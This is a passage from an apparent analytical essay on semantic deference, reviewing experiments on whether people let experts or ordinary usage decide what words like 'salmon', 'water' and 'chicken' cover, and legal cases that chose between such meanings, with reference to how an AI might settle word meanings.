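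### Why agreement overstates deference

In the simple modification condition, students agreed with the biologists' yes 87.5% of the time and with the shoppers' yes 86.4% of the time. When nobody gave a verdict, 96% of answers were yes. The high agreement with the biologists therefore does not show strong deference, since most of these students would have called the food a salmon or an apple anyway.

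The swing is a better measure because it ignores people who never change their answer. A student who says yes to everything agrees with half the verdicts, since each food comes with one yes and one no, but has a swing of zero. With equal numbers of yes and no verdicts, the two measures are related by

agreement = 50% + swing / 2

The students agreed with about 82% of the biologists' verdicts in the simple modification condition, which corresponds to a swing of 63 points. That swing may overstate deference to experts, because people might shift toward any group's opinion. Subtracting the swing toward the shoppers' opinions leaves about 40 points in the simple modification condition, 36 when half the genes came from the same group and 23 when half came from outside it, for an average of 33.

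Whether to subtract the shoppers' swing depends on why people followed the shoppers. Braisby points out that shoppers generally aren't experts on genes, so essentialism gives no reason to follow them, and he raises the possibility that people were merely conforming. But shoppers are also ordinary users of the word "salmon," so someone who thinks common usage settles what the word covers has a good reason to follow them. That would also be deference, but to a different authority. On this reading, the experiment compared two of the candidates for G, and the scientists had more influence, with an average swing of 54 points against 21 for the shoppers.

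Students read the same story twice with only the verdict reversed, so they could also easily guess what the experimenter was interested in. Some may have changed their answers because they thought Braisby expected them to. The comparison with shoppers controls for this only if students felt as much pressure to agree with shoppers as with experts.

### Chemists and consistent followers

Braisby's next study, *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* (2003), used water, salt, soap and vitamin C. In each story, a new process had changed the substance so much that the manufacturers had to give it a new chemical formula. Without hearing a verdict, 60 students said yes about half the time. To choose the experts, Braisby had 30 other people rate various occupations for knowledge and trustworthiness. Chemists scored highest, at 5.7 out of 7, and shoppers scored 2.3.

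Another 60 students heard the chemists' verdicts. Out of four substances, they said yes to an average of 3.0 when the chemists said yes and 0.4 when the chemists said no, a difference of 65 percentage points. (One passage misprints this as 55%.) For 60 more students who heard from shoppers, the averages were 1.9 and 1.1, a difference of 20 points. The gap of 45 points between chemists and shoppers is larger than the average gap of 33 for the foods, which fits the view that scientists have a stronger claim to authority in chemistry than in biology. This is only weak evidence, because the stories also differed in many other ways.

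The averages also hide large differences between people. Half of the students who heard from chemists followed them on every substance. Six never changed an answer, one always contradicted the chemists, and the other 23 were inconsistent, mostly following the chemists on some substances but not others. Only nine of the 60 students who heard from shoppers (15%) followed them every time. Braisby subtracts this 15% from the 50% who always followed the chemists, and estimates that 35% of people consistently did so because of the chemists' expertise.

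Braisby recounts a 1990 experiment in which Barbara Malt asked people what they would do about an object that seemed halfway between two categories. For natural kinds, such as a tree between an oak and a maple, 75% chose to ask an expert. For artifacts, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63% said to call it whichever you want. The result for natural kinds might suggest more deference than Braisby's students showed, but people who ask an expert may still reject the answer, as many of those students did.

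Braisby and Hanlon (2010), in *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, retested the four foods with 20 students and 20 employed people from the surrounding neighborhood. They used only the simple modification story, with biologists as the only experts. Of the participants, 53% always followed the biologists, 35% never did and 13% were mixed. The averages they report imply that yes answers rose from 30% to 92% when the biologists' verdict changed from no to yes. This 62-point difference is close to the 63 points found in 2001, so the study replicated the basic effect in a sample that was only half students.

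According to the same paper, Braisby's earlier participants deferred in only about a third of cases involving biological categories. This figure measures something different from the 53%, which is the share of people who followed the biologists every time, including those who would have followed anybody. The one-third figure is probably the average of 33 points that remains after subtracting the shoppers' influence, although Braisby and Hanlon don't show how they calculated it. They had no group that heard from shoppers, but if 15% of their participants would always have followed shoppers too, as in the chemical study, only 38% would have been following the biologists for their expertise.

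### What the followers may have been thinking

A student who hears that biologists don't count a modified salmon as a salmon may conclude that the modification was drastic. The student would then be deferring to the biologists about what the fish is like (epistemic deference) rather than about what the word "salmon" means (semantic deference).

Braisby and Hanlon also asked whether the altered apple was a fruit, the altered salmon a fish, and so on, which the biologists had not addressed. When the biologists denied that the object was the food named in the story, participants denied that it belonged to the broader category about 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the biologists said it was that food. Something can fail to be an apple and still be a fruit, so many participants probably inferred that the object was very strange.

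Participants would have eaten the food at a friend's dinner party about 78% of the time when the biologists said yes and 68% when they said no. That difference of about 10 points is small next to the 62-point swing in what they called it. Politeness may partly explain why the difference was so small, since the answers about serving the food to their own guests imply a swing of about 30 points. Still, people who changed the name so readily don't seem to have thought that the food itself had become dangerous or disgusting. The verdicts probably changed both what participants believed about the food and how they used the word, but the experiment can't show how much they changed each.

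Willingness to follow experts may also depend more on a person's general character than on their views about salmon. Braisby and Hanlon had participants search for simple shapes hidden in complicated drawings. People who do poorly on this test are called field dependent, because their surroundings strongly influence their perception. Among field-dependent participants, 89% always followed the biologists, compared with 23% of the others. Braisby and Hanlon suggest that field-dependent people are more sensitive to social information. However, they describe the study as exploratory, and 40 people is a small sample for such a comparison.

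The evidence about young children is weaker. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Precursors of Early Developing Essentialist Beliefs*, showed 262 children aged three to five an object that looked like a cross between a spoon and a key, called it a spoon, and asked whether it belonged in a bowl or with a car. Children who accepted the label by choosing the bowl gave somewhat more essentialist answers to later questions about animals and people. That fits Braisby's assumption that essentialism and deference go together. But the children were deferring to an adult's knowledge of the language rather than to scientific expertise, and the result depends on a single question and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

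### Asking people whether experts matter

Thorne, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Concept Appraisal*, asked people directly about experts. In their first study, participants rated 160 categories of people, recreations, health conditions, and plants and animals. One group used a five-point deference scale, which ran from categories with experts "who could tell you everything you need to know" to categories with no such experts, where everyone is entitled to an opinion.

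Participants agreed about which categories had experts, in the sense that their average ratings were reliable. The measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, was above 0.86 for this and the seven other scales. However, alpha rises with the number of raters, so it can be high even when individuals differ a lot. For k raters whose ratings have an average correlation of r with one another,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

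With 50 raters, roughly the size of each group, an average correlation of only 0.11 between pairs of raters produces an alpha of 0.86. The high alpha is therefore consistent with Braisby's finding that people differ sharply in how they defer.

People gave higher deference ratings to categories they knew less about (r = −0.44) and to those where they expected a new fact about some members to hold for the rest (r = 0.64). Both results make sense if people look to experts for information. But when other participants made predictions about such categories, the link with deference was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.31). In a later study, Thorne and colleagues compared broad categories such as mammals with narrower ones such as dogs and spaniels. The average deference rating was near the middle of the scale at every level.

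None of this shows whether people let experts define words. The scale measures whether people think experts know everything one needs to know about the things in a category, such as plants and animals. Someone could think this about salmon and still believe that shoppers decide what to call a salmon.

### Effects that last for hours

People who answer a question seconds after hearing a verdict may go along with it only for the moment. In *Conceptual Revision in Action*, Landes and Reuter (2025) tried to rule this out by delaying the questions. They gave 730 people online a short explanation of why scientists count birds as dinosaurs or why they no longer count Pluto as a planet. Later, typically after about five hours, they used a different account to run a survey that mixed questions about dinosaurs or Pluto with questions on unrelated topics. They compared the answers of the 548 people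 who took this second survey without guessing its purpose with those of 361 people who had read no explanation.

People who had read an explanation were much more likely to sort a seagull with the dinosaurs or to leave Pluto out of the planets. Other tasks asked people to complete a sentence such as "Pluto is ..." or to list features that came to mind. On these tasks, the share of people who called Pluto a planet was about 20 percentage points lower among those who had read an explanation. But people who had just read that birds are dinosaurs were not significantly less likely to describe dinosaurs as extinct.

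Landes and Reuter consider several explanations for the difference. One is that Pluto's demotion was already better known. In a follow-up study, 49% of participants agreed that Pluto is "technically" not a planet, while only 16% agreed that eagles are "technically" dinosaurs. Another explanation is that people learned a second, scientific sense of "dinosaur" and kept the everyday one, as many do with "fruit." They would then use the scientific sense in what looks like a science quiz and the everyday sense elsewhere.

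This design deals with the pressure to please the experimenter much better than Braisby's did. But the participants read reasons as well as a verdict, with quotations from NASA and *Scientific American*, and no group read the same reasons from people without expertise. The experiment therefore shows that scientists' explanations can change how people sort things hours later, but not how much of the change came from the scientists' authority.

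### Separating a new sense from a correction

A survey proposed by De Brabanter and Leclercq (2019), in *Proposition d'une enquête empirique sur les intuitions « externalistes » des locuteurs*, would ask people whether they had switched to another sense. Participants first sort pictures into four groups, from "completely" a piece of furniture to "not at all." The pictures show a chair, a bookcase, a piano, a rug and a corded telephone. Participants then receive some information and may sort the pictures again. The information comes in four kinds:

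- how often American students named each object when asked to list furniture (90% listed chairs, and 1% listed telephones)
- features that might belong to the participant's own definition, such as being movable or useful for storage
- a current expert definition
- what a future science of furniture might conclude, for instance that telephones don't count

Participants who change their answer are then asked whether they now understand the original sense better or have a different sense in mind. Braisby never asked this question, which would help identify people who called the modified salmon "not a salmon" only in a biologist's sense.

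For "furniture," however, the expert definition comes from a dictionary. De Brabanter and Leclercq themselves later denied that dictionaries are a separate source of meaning, so someone who follows this one may be deferring to common usage. Participants might also accept the future science's conclusions either because the scientists have discovered something about furniture or because they are now entitled to define the word. Both groups would re-sort the telephone in the same way, so their answers wouldn't show which reason they had.

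Two abstracts describe plans to extend the method to social terms. *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism* would compare "bird" with "summer," "contract" and "rape" to see whether people treat each word as naming something whose nature researchers could discover. *Empirical investigation of indexical externalism about "social-kind" terms* would count a significant change in people's responses after they hear about future discoveries as evidence that they do. Both abstracts describe the survey as still in progress and give no results, so there is still very little evidence on deference about social terms.

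### From dispositions to meanings

Better surveys would still measure only people's dispositions, and philosophers disagree about whether these affect what words mean. De Brabanter and Leclercq think they do, arguing that a word's meaning depends on outside sources because speakers defer to those sources. They add that Putnam and Burge relied on intuitions about how speakers behave, so philosophers can't completely ignore what speakers actually think when developing theories of meaning. But if Cappelen and Deutsch are right that a shared history of use gives people a shared meaning, a student's refusal to follow biologists doesn't affect what "salmon" covers. On Putnam's account of "water," a student who refuses to follow chemists may be wrong about what is in the bottle.

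Under the rule G = d(p, t), the questioner's own disposition to defer determines the authority for each term. Braisby and Hanlon's results suggest that this rule would assign different authorities to different people for the same word. An AI using it to decide whether a modified salmon was a salmon would follow the biologists for about half of these questioners and not for another third. It couldn't rely on the type of word to predict who would defer. In the chemical study, all four substances were familiar household ones, but people who followed the chemists on only some of them differed on which ones.

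So a developer would have to find out how each questioner defers, and a quick survey might not be enough. Most of Braisby's participants were psychology students judging purchases they had never made, and nothing depended on their answers. Someone with a fish allergy who asks whether a modified salmon is still a salmon might give much more weight to biologists, while a cook might care only about the taste. De Brabanter and Leclercq planned to include an invented natural kind in their survey because earlier researchers suspected that people accept surprising discoveries more easily about fictional kinds than about real ones. If that is true, stories about imaginary foods and processes may make people seem more deferential than they are about familiar ones.

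## Experiments on how ordinary and expert classifications differ

Choosing "ordinary users" or "scientists" as the group G settles what a word covers only if members of that group use the word the same way. Several experiments bear on whether they do. Unlike Braisby's studies of deference, most ask people to classify things without first telling them what biologists or shoppers think.

### Tea, salt water and H₂O

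If ordinary speakers used "water" as a name for H₂O, they would apply it to the liquids they think contain the most H₂O. Barbara Malt tested this prediction on 159 undergraduates in *Water is not H2O* (1994). The students estimated that tea was 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%, though English speakers call salt water, but not tea, "water." They also thought most of the other liquids outside the category were more than half H₂O. A liquid's importance in human life predicted how typical an example of water they considered it better than its composition did.

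The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea and coffee are water too, and that people call them something else only because a more specific name is available. If so, Malt measured what people call liquids, not what they think the liquids are. But if a guest asks whether there is any water on the table, a "yes" that refers to the teapot would mislead them, so an AI answering such questions has to follow what people call things.

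Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated Malt's experiments in Italy with chemists and laypeople. For liquids that people call water, the chemists' estimates averaged 96% H₂O and the laypeople's 69%. For liquids that people don't call water, the averages were 68% and 51%, while the true average for these liquids was about 76%. The chemists did not sort liquids by composition alone, since their average estimate was 96% for one liquid not called water and 85% for one of the waters.

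In another experiment, 62 chemists and 48 laypeople judged whether sentences were acceptable. Both groups were about equally willing to accept that something was "a type of water," but the chemists were more willing than the laypeople to accept that it was "only partly water," even for liquids that everyone calls water. The chemists seem to use "water" in the ordinary way to name liquids and in a stricter way to describe what liquids are made of. Whether a developer finds that experts and laypeople agree about water could therefore depend on which sentence the developer uses.

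### Whether the liquid on Twin Earth is water

Putnam expected his readers to agree that XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, is not water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), gave 600 people online stories similar to Putnam's. Some read about astronauts who land on a planet where the lakes and rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but contains no H₂O. In the story, scientists report that the liquid belongs to a different scientific category, but that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification." Others read similar stories about gold and tigers.

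Participants chose one of three statements. The first was that the liquid was water, and the second was that it was not. The third was that there is a sense in which it is water, but that "if you think about what it really means to be water," there is also a sense in which it is not truly water at all. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each statement, counting only those who answered two comprehension questions correctly.

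| Story | Is a member of the kind | Is not a member | Is in one sense, is not in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 21 | 25 | 54 |
| Gold | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Tigers | 21 | 37 | 42 |

Tobia and his co-authors conclude that people have two criteria for such words, one based on appearance and one based on underlying nature. But in a second set of stories, the liquid, metal or animal met neither criterion, and between 15% and 25% of participants still chose the third statement. The average across the three stories was 20%, compared with 55% when the appearance matched. The 35-point difference is a better estimate of how much appearance mattered than the 55% alone.

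Tobia and colleagues had another 182 people rate the two halves of the third statement separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.7 for the claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind and 4.4 for the claim that there is a sense in which it doesn't. Both are only slightly above the midpoint of 4. Someone who thought the liquid was a borderline case might answer the same way, just as people might say that a man of 5'11" is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing whether people talk that way about height.

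They also varied the reason for asking. Some participants learned that a university department had to provide its students with water for a practical test, and others that a town prohibited unapproved home pools of water. People were more inclined to call the liquid "water" under the town's rule. A story about genetically modified salmon produced a similar effect, both in an online sample and among 193 graduate students, mostly at elite universities. These effects were small, and context accounted for roughly 4% to 7% of the variation in ratings, but they fit the argument that what a question covers depends on its purpose.

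Tobia and colleagues suggest that the graduate students' answers are evidence against the view that better-educated speakers use stricter criteria. The answers are weak evidence about experts on fish, because most of the students were in economics, political science or neuroscience.

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, had already argued that the meaning of a natural kind term shifts with the conversational setting. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) found in three experiments that ordinary speakers treat both appearance and underlying nature as central. But in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), 600 online participants read about newly discovered samples that looked just like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, and each answered one of three types of question set. Their answers fit the view that underlying nature is the only criterion, and did not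 match what the view that these terms are ambiguous predicts.

### How the wording can produce the conflict

All these studies used similar stories, so the way they asked for an answer may explain much of the disagreement. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja let participants answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no." 17% did so, compared with the 42% to 68% who chose the two-sense statement in the later study.

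Neither percentage is a reliable count of how many people have two concepts of water. Someone who thinks that the liquid looks like water but isn't water could easily choose Tobia and colleagues' statement, because it mentions the resemblance before stating what water really is. The story also encourages this answer by describing the difference as one that matters only to scientific classification. The other option, a bare "yes and no," may sound like a contradiction or a refusal to decide.

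People can answer differently when asked whether a statement is true and when asked what a word in it refers to. *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Koch and Wiegmann 2022) describes a group from Earth who arrive on Twin Earth in 1750. One of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says, "There is water in the pond." About 15% of participants said her statement was literally true, but when asked which liquid Mary refers to by "water," about half chose either XYZ alone or both XYZ and H₂O. Across this experiment and a matching one about salt, between 26% and 39% of participants judged the statement false but also said that the word referred to the substance in front of the speaker.

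Those answers look inconsistent, since it would be true to say that there is XYZ in the pond. Koch and Wiegmann think many participants took the second question to be about what Mary had in mind, which was obviously the liquid in the pond, rather than about what her word covers.

Koch and Wiegmann also trained their participants, because in pilot studies some people had counted a statement as true if the speaker believed it. In one exercise, Laura tells a friend that tomatoes are on special offer, not knowing that the offer has just ended. Participants had to recognize that her statement is false even though she has good reason to believe it. About a quarter failed the training and did not continue. Koch and Wiegmann suspect that the training explains why more of their participants agreed with Putnam than in some earlier studies. That is plausible, but the exercises may also have taught people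 to look for hidden facts that make a sincere statement false, and the Twin Earth story contains such a fact.

Devitt and Porter object to surveys of this kind more generally. They think asking people what a word refers to tests amateur theories about language, and asking whether a statement is true "puts words into the mouth" of the participant. They preferred to have people write their own sentences. Their story, adapted from one by Nichols and colleagues, was about the "catoblepas," a bull-like animal with scales and poisonous breath that medieval researchers described after seeing wildebeests and misunderstanding what they saw. Catoblepas exist, and are wildebeests, if the word covers what those researchers observed, but they have never existed if it covers whatever fits the description.

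They had hoped this method would support the first answer, the one Putnam's account favors, but they found evidence for both answers. Participants contradicted themselves as well as one another. An earlier experiment by Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) had found similar contradictions. In one case, participants judged two statements about an animal called Tibby: that she is a cat, although people were wrong to think she was a mammal, and that she is not a cat, although she is a robot controlled from Mars. They could consistently accept only one, but a significant number accepted both or rejected both.

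Devitt and Porter conclude that no single theory fits all natural kind terms. They also doubt that experiments like their own are good tests, because people may not be competent to use a word they have only just encountered, or to apply a word to a far-fetched story. If they are right, surveys will be least reliable in the cases where an AI with unfamiliar categories would most need them. Many of the outcomes that the SmartVault might bring about are strange cases, like that of a robot that everyone has mistaken for a cat.

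### After forty years of misuse

Koch and Wiegmann designed their experiments to test whether a word can change what it refers to without anyone intending it. Kripke's account seems to rule this out, because each speaker in the chain intends to use the word for the same thing as the speaker before. Gareth Evans objected that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and now names an island, although apparently nobody meant to change it. He proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it. People who lived among lakes of XYZ for long enough would get most of their beliefs about "water" from XYZ.

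In one version, Mary's group settles on Twin Earth and spends 40 years drinking the liquid, bathing in it and calling it "water." In the other, the group falls asleep for 40 years, so its members hardly ever use the word. In both, Mary then points to the same pond and repeats her statement. The second experiment has the same structure, with salt in place of water. Each experiment had 200 participants, divided between the two versions. The table shows the percentage who judged the statement true at each time, and the percentage who changed their answer from false to true.

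| Word and version | True on arrival | True 40 years later | Changed from false to true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water," group asleep | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| "Water," group using the liquid | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| "Salt," group asleep | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| "Salt," group using the substance | 19 | 53 | 47 |

Time alone made little difference, but regular use changed many people's answers. Koch and Wiegmann take this as evidence against Kripke and for Evans. But about half or more of the participants in the regular-use versions still judged the statement false after 40 years. Evans expected a long period of confusion in which the name has no definite referent, and participants could not express this because they could answer only "true" or "false".

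Going by the majority of participants, "salt" has come to cover the new substance and "water" has not, although the two communities misused their words for equally long and in much the same way. With only about 100 people in each version, 53% is not reliably different from half. These results suggest that if an AI's mistaken use of a word spread for decades, a large share of speakers would come to regard its answers as true, but the results don't show when the word's meaning would change.

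### Variation among ordinary speakers

Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), tried to count how many versions of a concept ordinary people have. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale. Each person judged 36 pairs against a single animal or politician and saw every pair twice. People repeated their answer 88% of the time, so carelessness alone does not explain why they differed from one another.

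Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to cluster people who gave similar answers. The model adds a cluster only when doing so explains the answers much better. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. After allowing for versions their sample had probably missed, they estimated that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 versions in the population. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged features such as whether a seal is graceful, gave similar numbers.

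The sizes of the clusters matter more than how many there are. If the clusters contain shares s₁, s₂, …, sₖ of the population, the probability that two people chosen at random have the same version is

P = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Marti and colleagues estimate that P, the probability that two randomly chosen people have the same version of a concept, ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. Because P is the sum of the squared shares of all the versions, the most common version has a share between P and √P. For the animal with the most agreement, between about 70% and 84% of people had the same version. For the animal with the least agreement, no version had a majority, since even the most common one was shared by at most about 37% of people.

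Participants were largely unaware of this variation. After each answer, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They typically guessed about two-thirds, even for answers that hardly anyone else gave.

But the experiment did not test which things people apply the words to. Two people may disagree about whether seals are graceful and still pick out the same animals as seals. In *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, Cohnitz and Haukioja ask more generally what kind of variation in people's use of such terms would matter, since people may apply a word differently without having different concepts. An older study by the linguist William Labov gives more direct evidence about what words cover. People in the study drew the boundary between cups and bowls in different places, and they disagreed more about unusual shapes than about typical ones.

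People's judgments about natural kinds also vary between countries. Mazzuca and colleagues report that Edouard Machery and colleagues gave people in ten countries two stories, one about a liquid like the one on Twin Earth and one about lemons that an explosion had turned into something like oranges. Indonesian and Indian participants were less likely than Americans to judge the liquid by its hidden nature but more likely to judge the fruit that way. So we can't simply rank populations by how much they care about a thing's hidden nature.

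### Variation among experts

Training can make people's judgments more alike. In the Italian study, the chemists' estimates of the percentage of H₂O in various waters had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 25 for laypeople. But the chemists shared a discipline, and experts on the same subject often come from different ones. Medin and colleagues found in 1997 that tree experts in different occupations sort trees differently, so choosing "tree experts" as G would not settle whose classification to use.

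Words shared by several professions can cause more serious trouble. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* describes workshops that the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer runs for climate scientists and economists. He asked participants to rate how far they agreed that risk is quantifiable, and whether a "conservative risk estimate" means the worst case or the least dramatic one. On a graph of the answers, the scientists clustered in one corner and the economists in the opposite corner, with no overlap. The economists, who calculate risks for a living, took a conservative estimate to cover the worst outcome, whereas the climate scientists took it to mean one that avoids a false alarm. This was a workshop exercise, not a controlled study, but the two readings could lead to opposite decisions about the same forecast.

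In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared laypeople and experts on scientific generics, which are general statements without a word such as "some" or "most," like "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." They recruited 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also ran two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

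All participants rated 18 research conclusions on five-point scales. One scale measured how widely they thought the conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people," and another measured how credible they found it. The table shows by how many scale points each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

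| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Other scientists | −0.23* | −0.12* |
| Other experts | +0.04* | 0.00* |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Researchers in the two relevant fields, psychology and biomedicine, read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, though by less than half a point. Experts from other fields, including humanities scholars, did not differ reliably from laypeople, but those groups were small. Putting a conclusion in the past tense lowered ratings of how widely it applied, by 0.49 points more among psychologists than among laypeople and by 0.24 points more among biomedical researchers than among laypeople.

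Part of the difference may come from what the experts know rather than how they read the sentence. A researcher who knows that a drug trial left out certain patients has a factual reason to think its conclusion applies less widely. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their questions did not fully separate how broad a claim sounds from how broadly people believe it applies.

The chatbots gave higher ratings than either the experts or the laypeople, although they had presumably learned from text written by both. A developer who substituted a chatbot's ratings for either group's would therefore get ratings that were too high. Running one chatbot 50 times is also more like asking one respondent 50 times than like polling 50 people, so the results describe that chatbot precisely but don't sample a population.

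### Combining the members of a group

"Ordinary users" and "experts" each name a collection of people whose answers vary. For a yes-or-no question, the share of a group that would say yes is

p(q, w; G) = Σᵢ vᵢ · aᵢ(q, w)

Here aᵢ is 1 if member i would answer yes to question q after fully understanding world w, and 0 otherwise. The weights vᵢ add up to 1 and determine how much each member's answer counts. Choosing G determines only whose answers go into the sum. A developer must still choose the weights and the share needed for a yes.

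Suppose a panel of climate scientists and economists has to say whether a forecast is conservative, and each member understands the word as De Meyer's participants did. If the forecast covers the worst case and every member knows everything about it, the economists will say yes and the climate scientists will say no. If the panel decides by majority with equal votes, the profession with more seats determines the answer. If the panel has to be unanimous, almost no forecast will count as conservative.

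Voting on each case separately can also produce a concept that nobody has. Suppose three people vote on what "diamond" covers. One excludes only laboratory-grown stones, another only stones too poor for jewelry, and the third only diamond dust. Each exclusion loses two to one, so the resulting concept includes all three and is broader than any voter's own. As Marti and colleagues note, the psychologists Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick warned in 1963 that the "average person" in psychological data may resemble no actual participant.

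An AI could keep the main versions of the members' concepts separate, rather than merge them, and ask the questioner which one they mean. It would probably have to raise the matter itself, because people who expect most others to share their version have little reason to say which one they are using.

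## How courts and scientific bodies have chosen between meanings

Courts often have to decide what a word covers because someone's money or rights depend on it. A judge who has heard merchants and professors and consulted dictionaries must still rule on whether a tax is due, and usually explains whose use of the word counted. Unlike survey answers, these explanations come from people who had to choose an authority and justify the choice. But judges also want rulings that others can predict and apply, so a good legal reason for preferring one meaning may not make a good theory of meaning.

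### Tomatoes and whale oil

In the spring of 1886, importers named Nix brought tomatoes into New York from the West Indies. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10% duty on vegetables but none on fruit. The collector of the port, Edward Hedden, charged the duty, and the importers sued to get it back.

The Supreme Court's summary of the case, which Cabinet magazine reprinted in 2006 as *It's a Vegetable, Goddamn It!*, shows that the evidence at trial was thin and that neither side called a botanist. The importers' lawyer read out dictionary definitions of "fruit" as the part of a plant that contains the seed. He then called two men who had sold fruit and vegetables for 30 years and asked whether the words had any special meaning in the trade. Neither man thought so, though one added that traders used "fruit" only for plants or parts of plants with seeds in them. Hedden's lawyer replied with the dictionary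 entries for "pea," "eggplant," "cucumber," "squash" and "pepper," presumably because these all contain seeds but people call them vegetables.

In *Nix v. Hedden*, the trial judge, Lacombe, directed the jury to find for Hedden. He reasoned that legislators choose the words of a tariff for the people it governs, "the community at large," which doesn't call tomatoes fruit. He knew only how people spoke in his own district, but assumed the rest of the country spoke the same way because nobody had offered evidence otherwise. One precedent he cited made an exception for words whose scientific meaning differs from the common one. "Fruit" seems to be such a word, so his ruling depended mostly on his argument that legislators write for the people a tariff governs.

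The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in *Nix v. Hedden* in 1893. Justice Horace Gray accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But buyers and sellers of food call all of these vegetables, and people eat them with the main part of dinner rather than for dessert. Gray held that judges know the ordinary meanings of English words without proof and may use dictionaries only as "aids to the memory." In practice, the judges relied on their own understanding as ordinary speakers. That was probably safe for tomatoes, but it is riskier for words that speakers understand differently, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their version of a concept, as Marti and colleagues found.

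Gray's opinion still allowed specialist usage to prevail over ordinary usage in other cases. On the same day, the US Supreme Court held in *Hedden v. Richard* that if a word in a tariff has a special meaning in some trade, courts should presume that the legislature used it in that sense. The Nix importers could not rely on this rule because their own witnesses had denied any special meaning.

Ordinary usage had also prevailed over science in a New York trial in 1818, described in the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*. State law required inspectors to check all "fish oil" sold in New York and set a penalty of $25 for each uninspected barrel. Samuel Judd bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil. When an inspector, James Maurice, demanded the penalty, Judd answered that whale oil isn't fish oil. Maurice's lawyers offered evidence that people commonly took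 "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture in support. Judd's side called Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and chemistry at Columbia, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man." The jury found for Maurice after 15 minutes.

Jurors don't give reasons, so this case is harder to interpret than *Nix*. These jurors may have believed that whales were fish, which on Dupré's view would have been true at the time. Or they may have believed Mitchill about whales and still thought that "fish oil" covered whale oil, since a phrase can cover more than its words suggest. Either way, the verdict fit the law's purpose of protecting the public from contaminated oil, because impure whale oil is as bad for its buyer as impure cod oil.

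Judd asked for a new trial. In the meantime, the legislature limited inspection to fish liver oil. Richard Riker, who had presided, took this as a sign that the old law had covered whale oil, and he refused Judd's request. But the legislators might equally have changed the law because the verdict had applied it in a way they never intended.

### Steel baffles

American patent law defers to a hypothetical specialist on what a patent's words mean. Edward Phillips invented steel-shell panels that builders can weld together into prison walls. His patent claimed panels with "internal steel baffles extending inwardly from the steel shell walls." He later accused AWH, which had marketed the panels, of using the invention without his consent. AWH's liability depended on whether a piece of steel at a right angle to the wall counts as a baffle. The trial judge thought it didn't, because the baffles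 described in the patent all stood at other angles. A group of appeal judges agreed, partly because the patent described baffles as deflecting bullets.

In 2005 all the judges of the appeal court reheard the case and reversed that ruling. They held in *Phillips v. AWH* that a patent term has the meaning it would have "to a person of ordinary skill in the art," where "the art" means the technical field. The judges reasoned that inventors usually have such skill and write for others who have it.

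The court's idealized reader has ordinary skill in the field rather than the greatest skill available, knows what people in the field knew when the inventor applied for the patent, and has read the whole patent, including the parts that explain the invention. This reader's understanding determines what a word in the patent means, unless the inventor gives the word a special definition there.

The judges trusted real experts much less than the imaginary one. They warned that experts who testify in a lawsuit may be biased, and told courts to discount testimony that clearly conflicts with the patent and its history. De Brabanter and colleagues similarly suggest that patients defer to their own doctor about facts but to the medical community about meaning, so a field's usage can have authority even if no individual from the field does.

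To interpret "baffles," the judges compared different parts of the patent. Phillips had made a separate, narrower claim to baffles angled to deflect bullets, which would have been redundant if every baffle had to be angled that way. Both sides had already accepted a dictionary definition of a baffle as something that checks or obstructs a flow, and the judges concluded that a skilled reader would give the word this general sense. The specialist and ordinary meanings were therefore the same for this word. The case is good evidence of which authority patent courts claim to follow, but not of how often the choice of authority changes the result.

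### What kind of chicken

In 1957 a Swiss company ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a New York exporter, and the heavier birds turned out to be stewing chicken, or older hens. The buyer sued, arguing that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying. The exporter argued that it meant any chicken of the right weight and quality. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960), Judge Henry Friendly noted that dictionaries gave both meanings.

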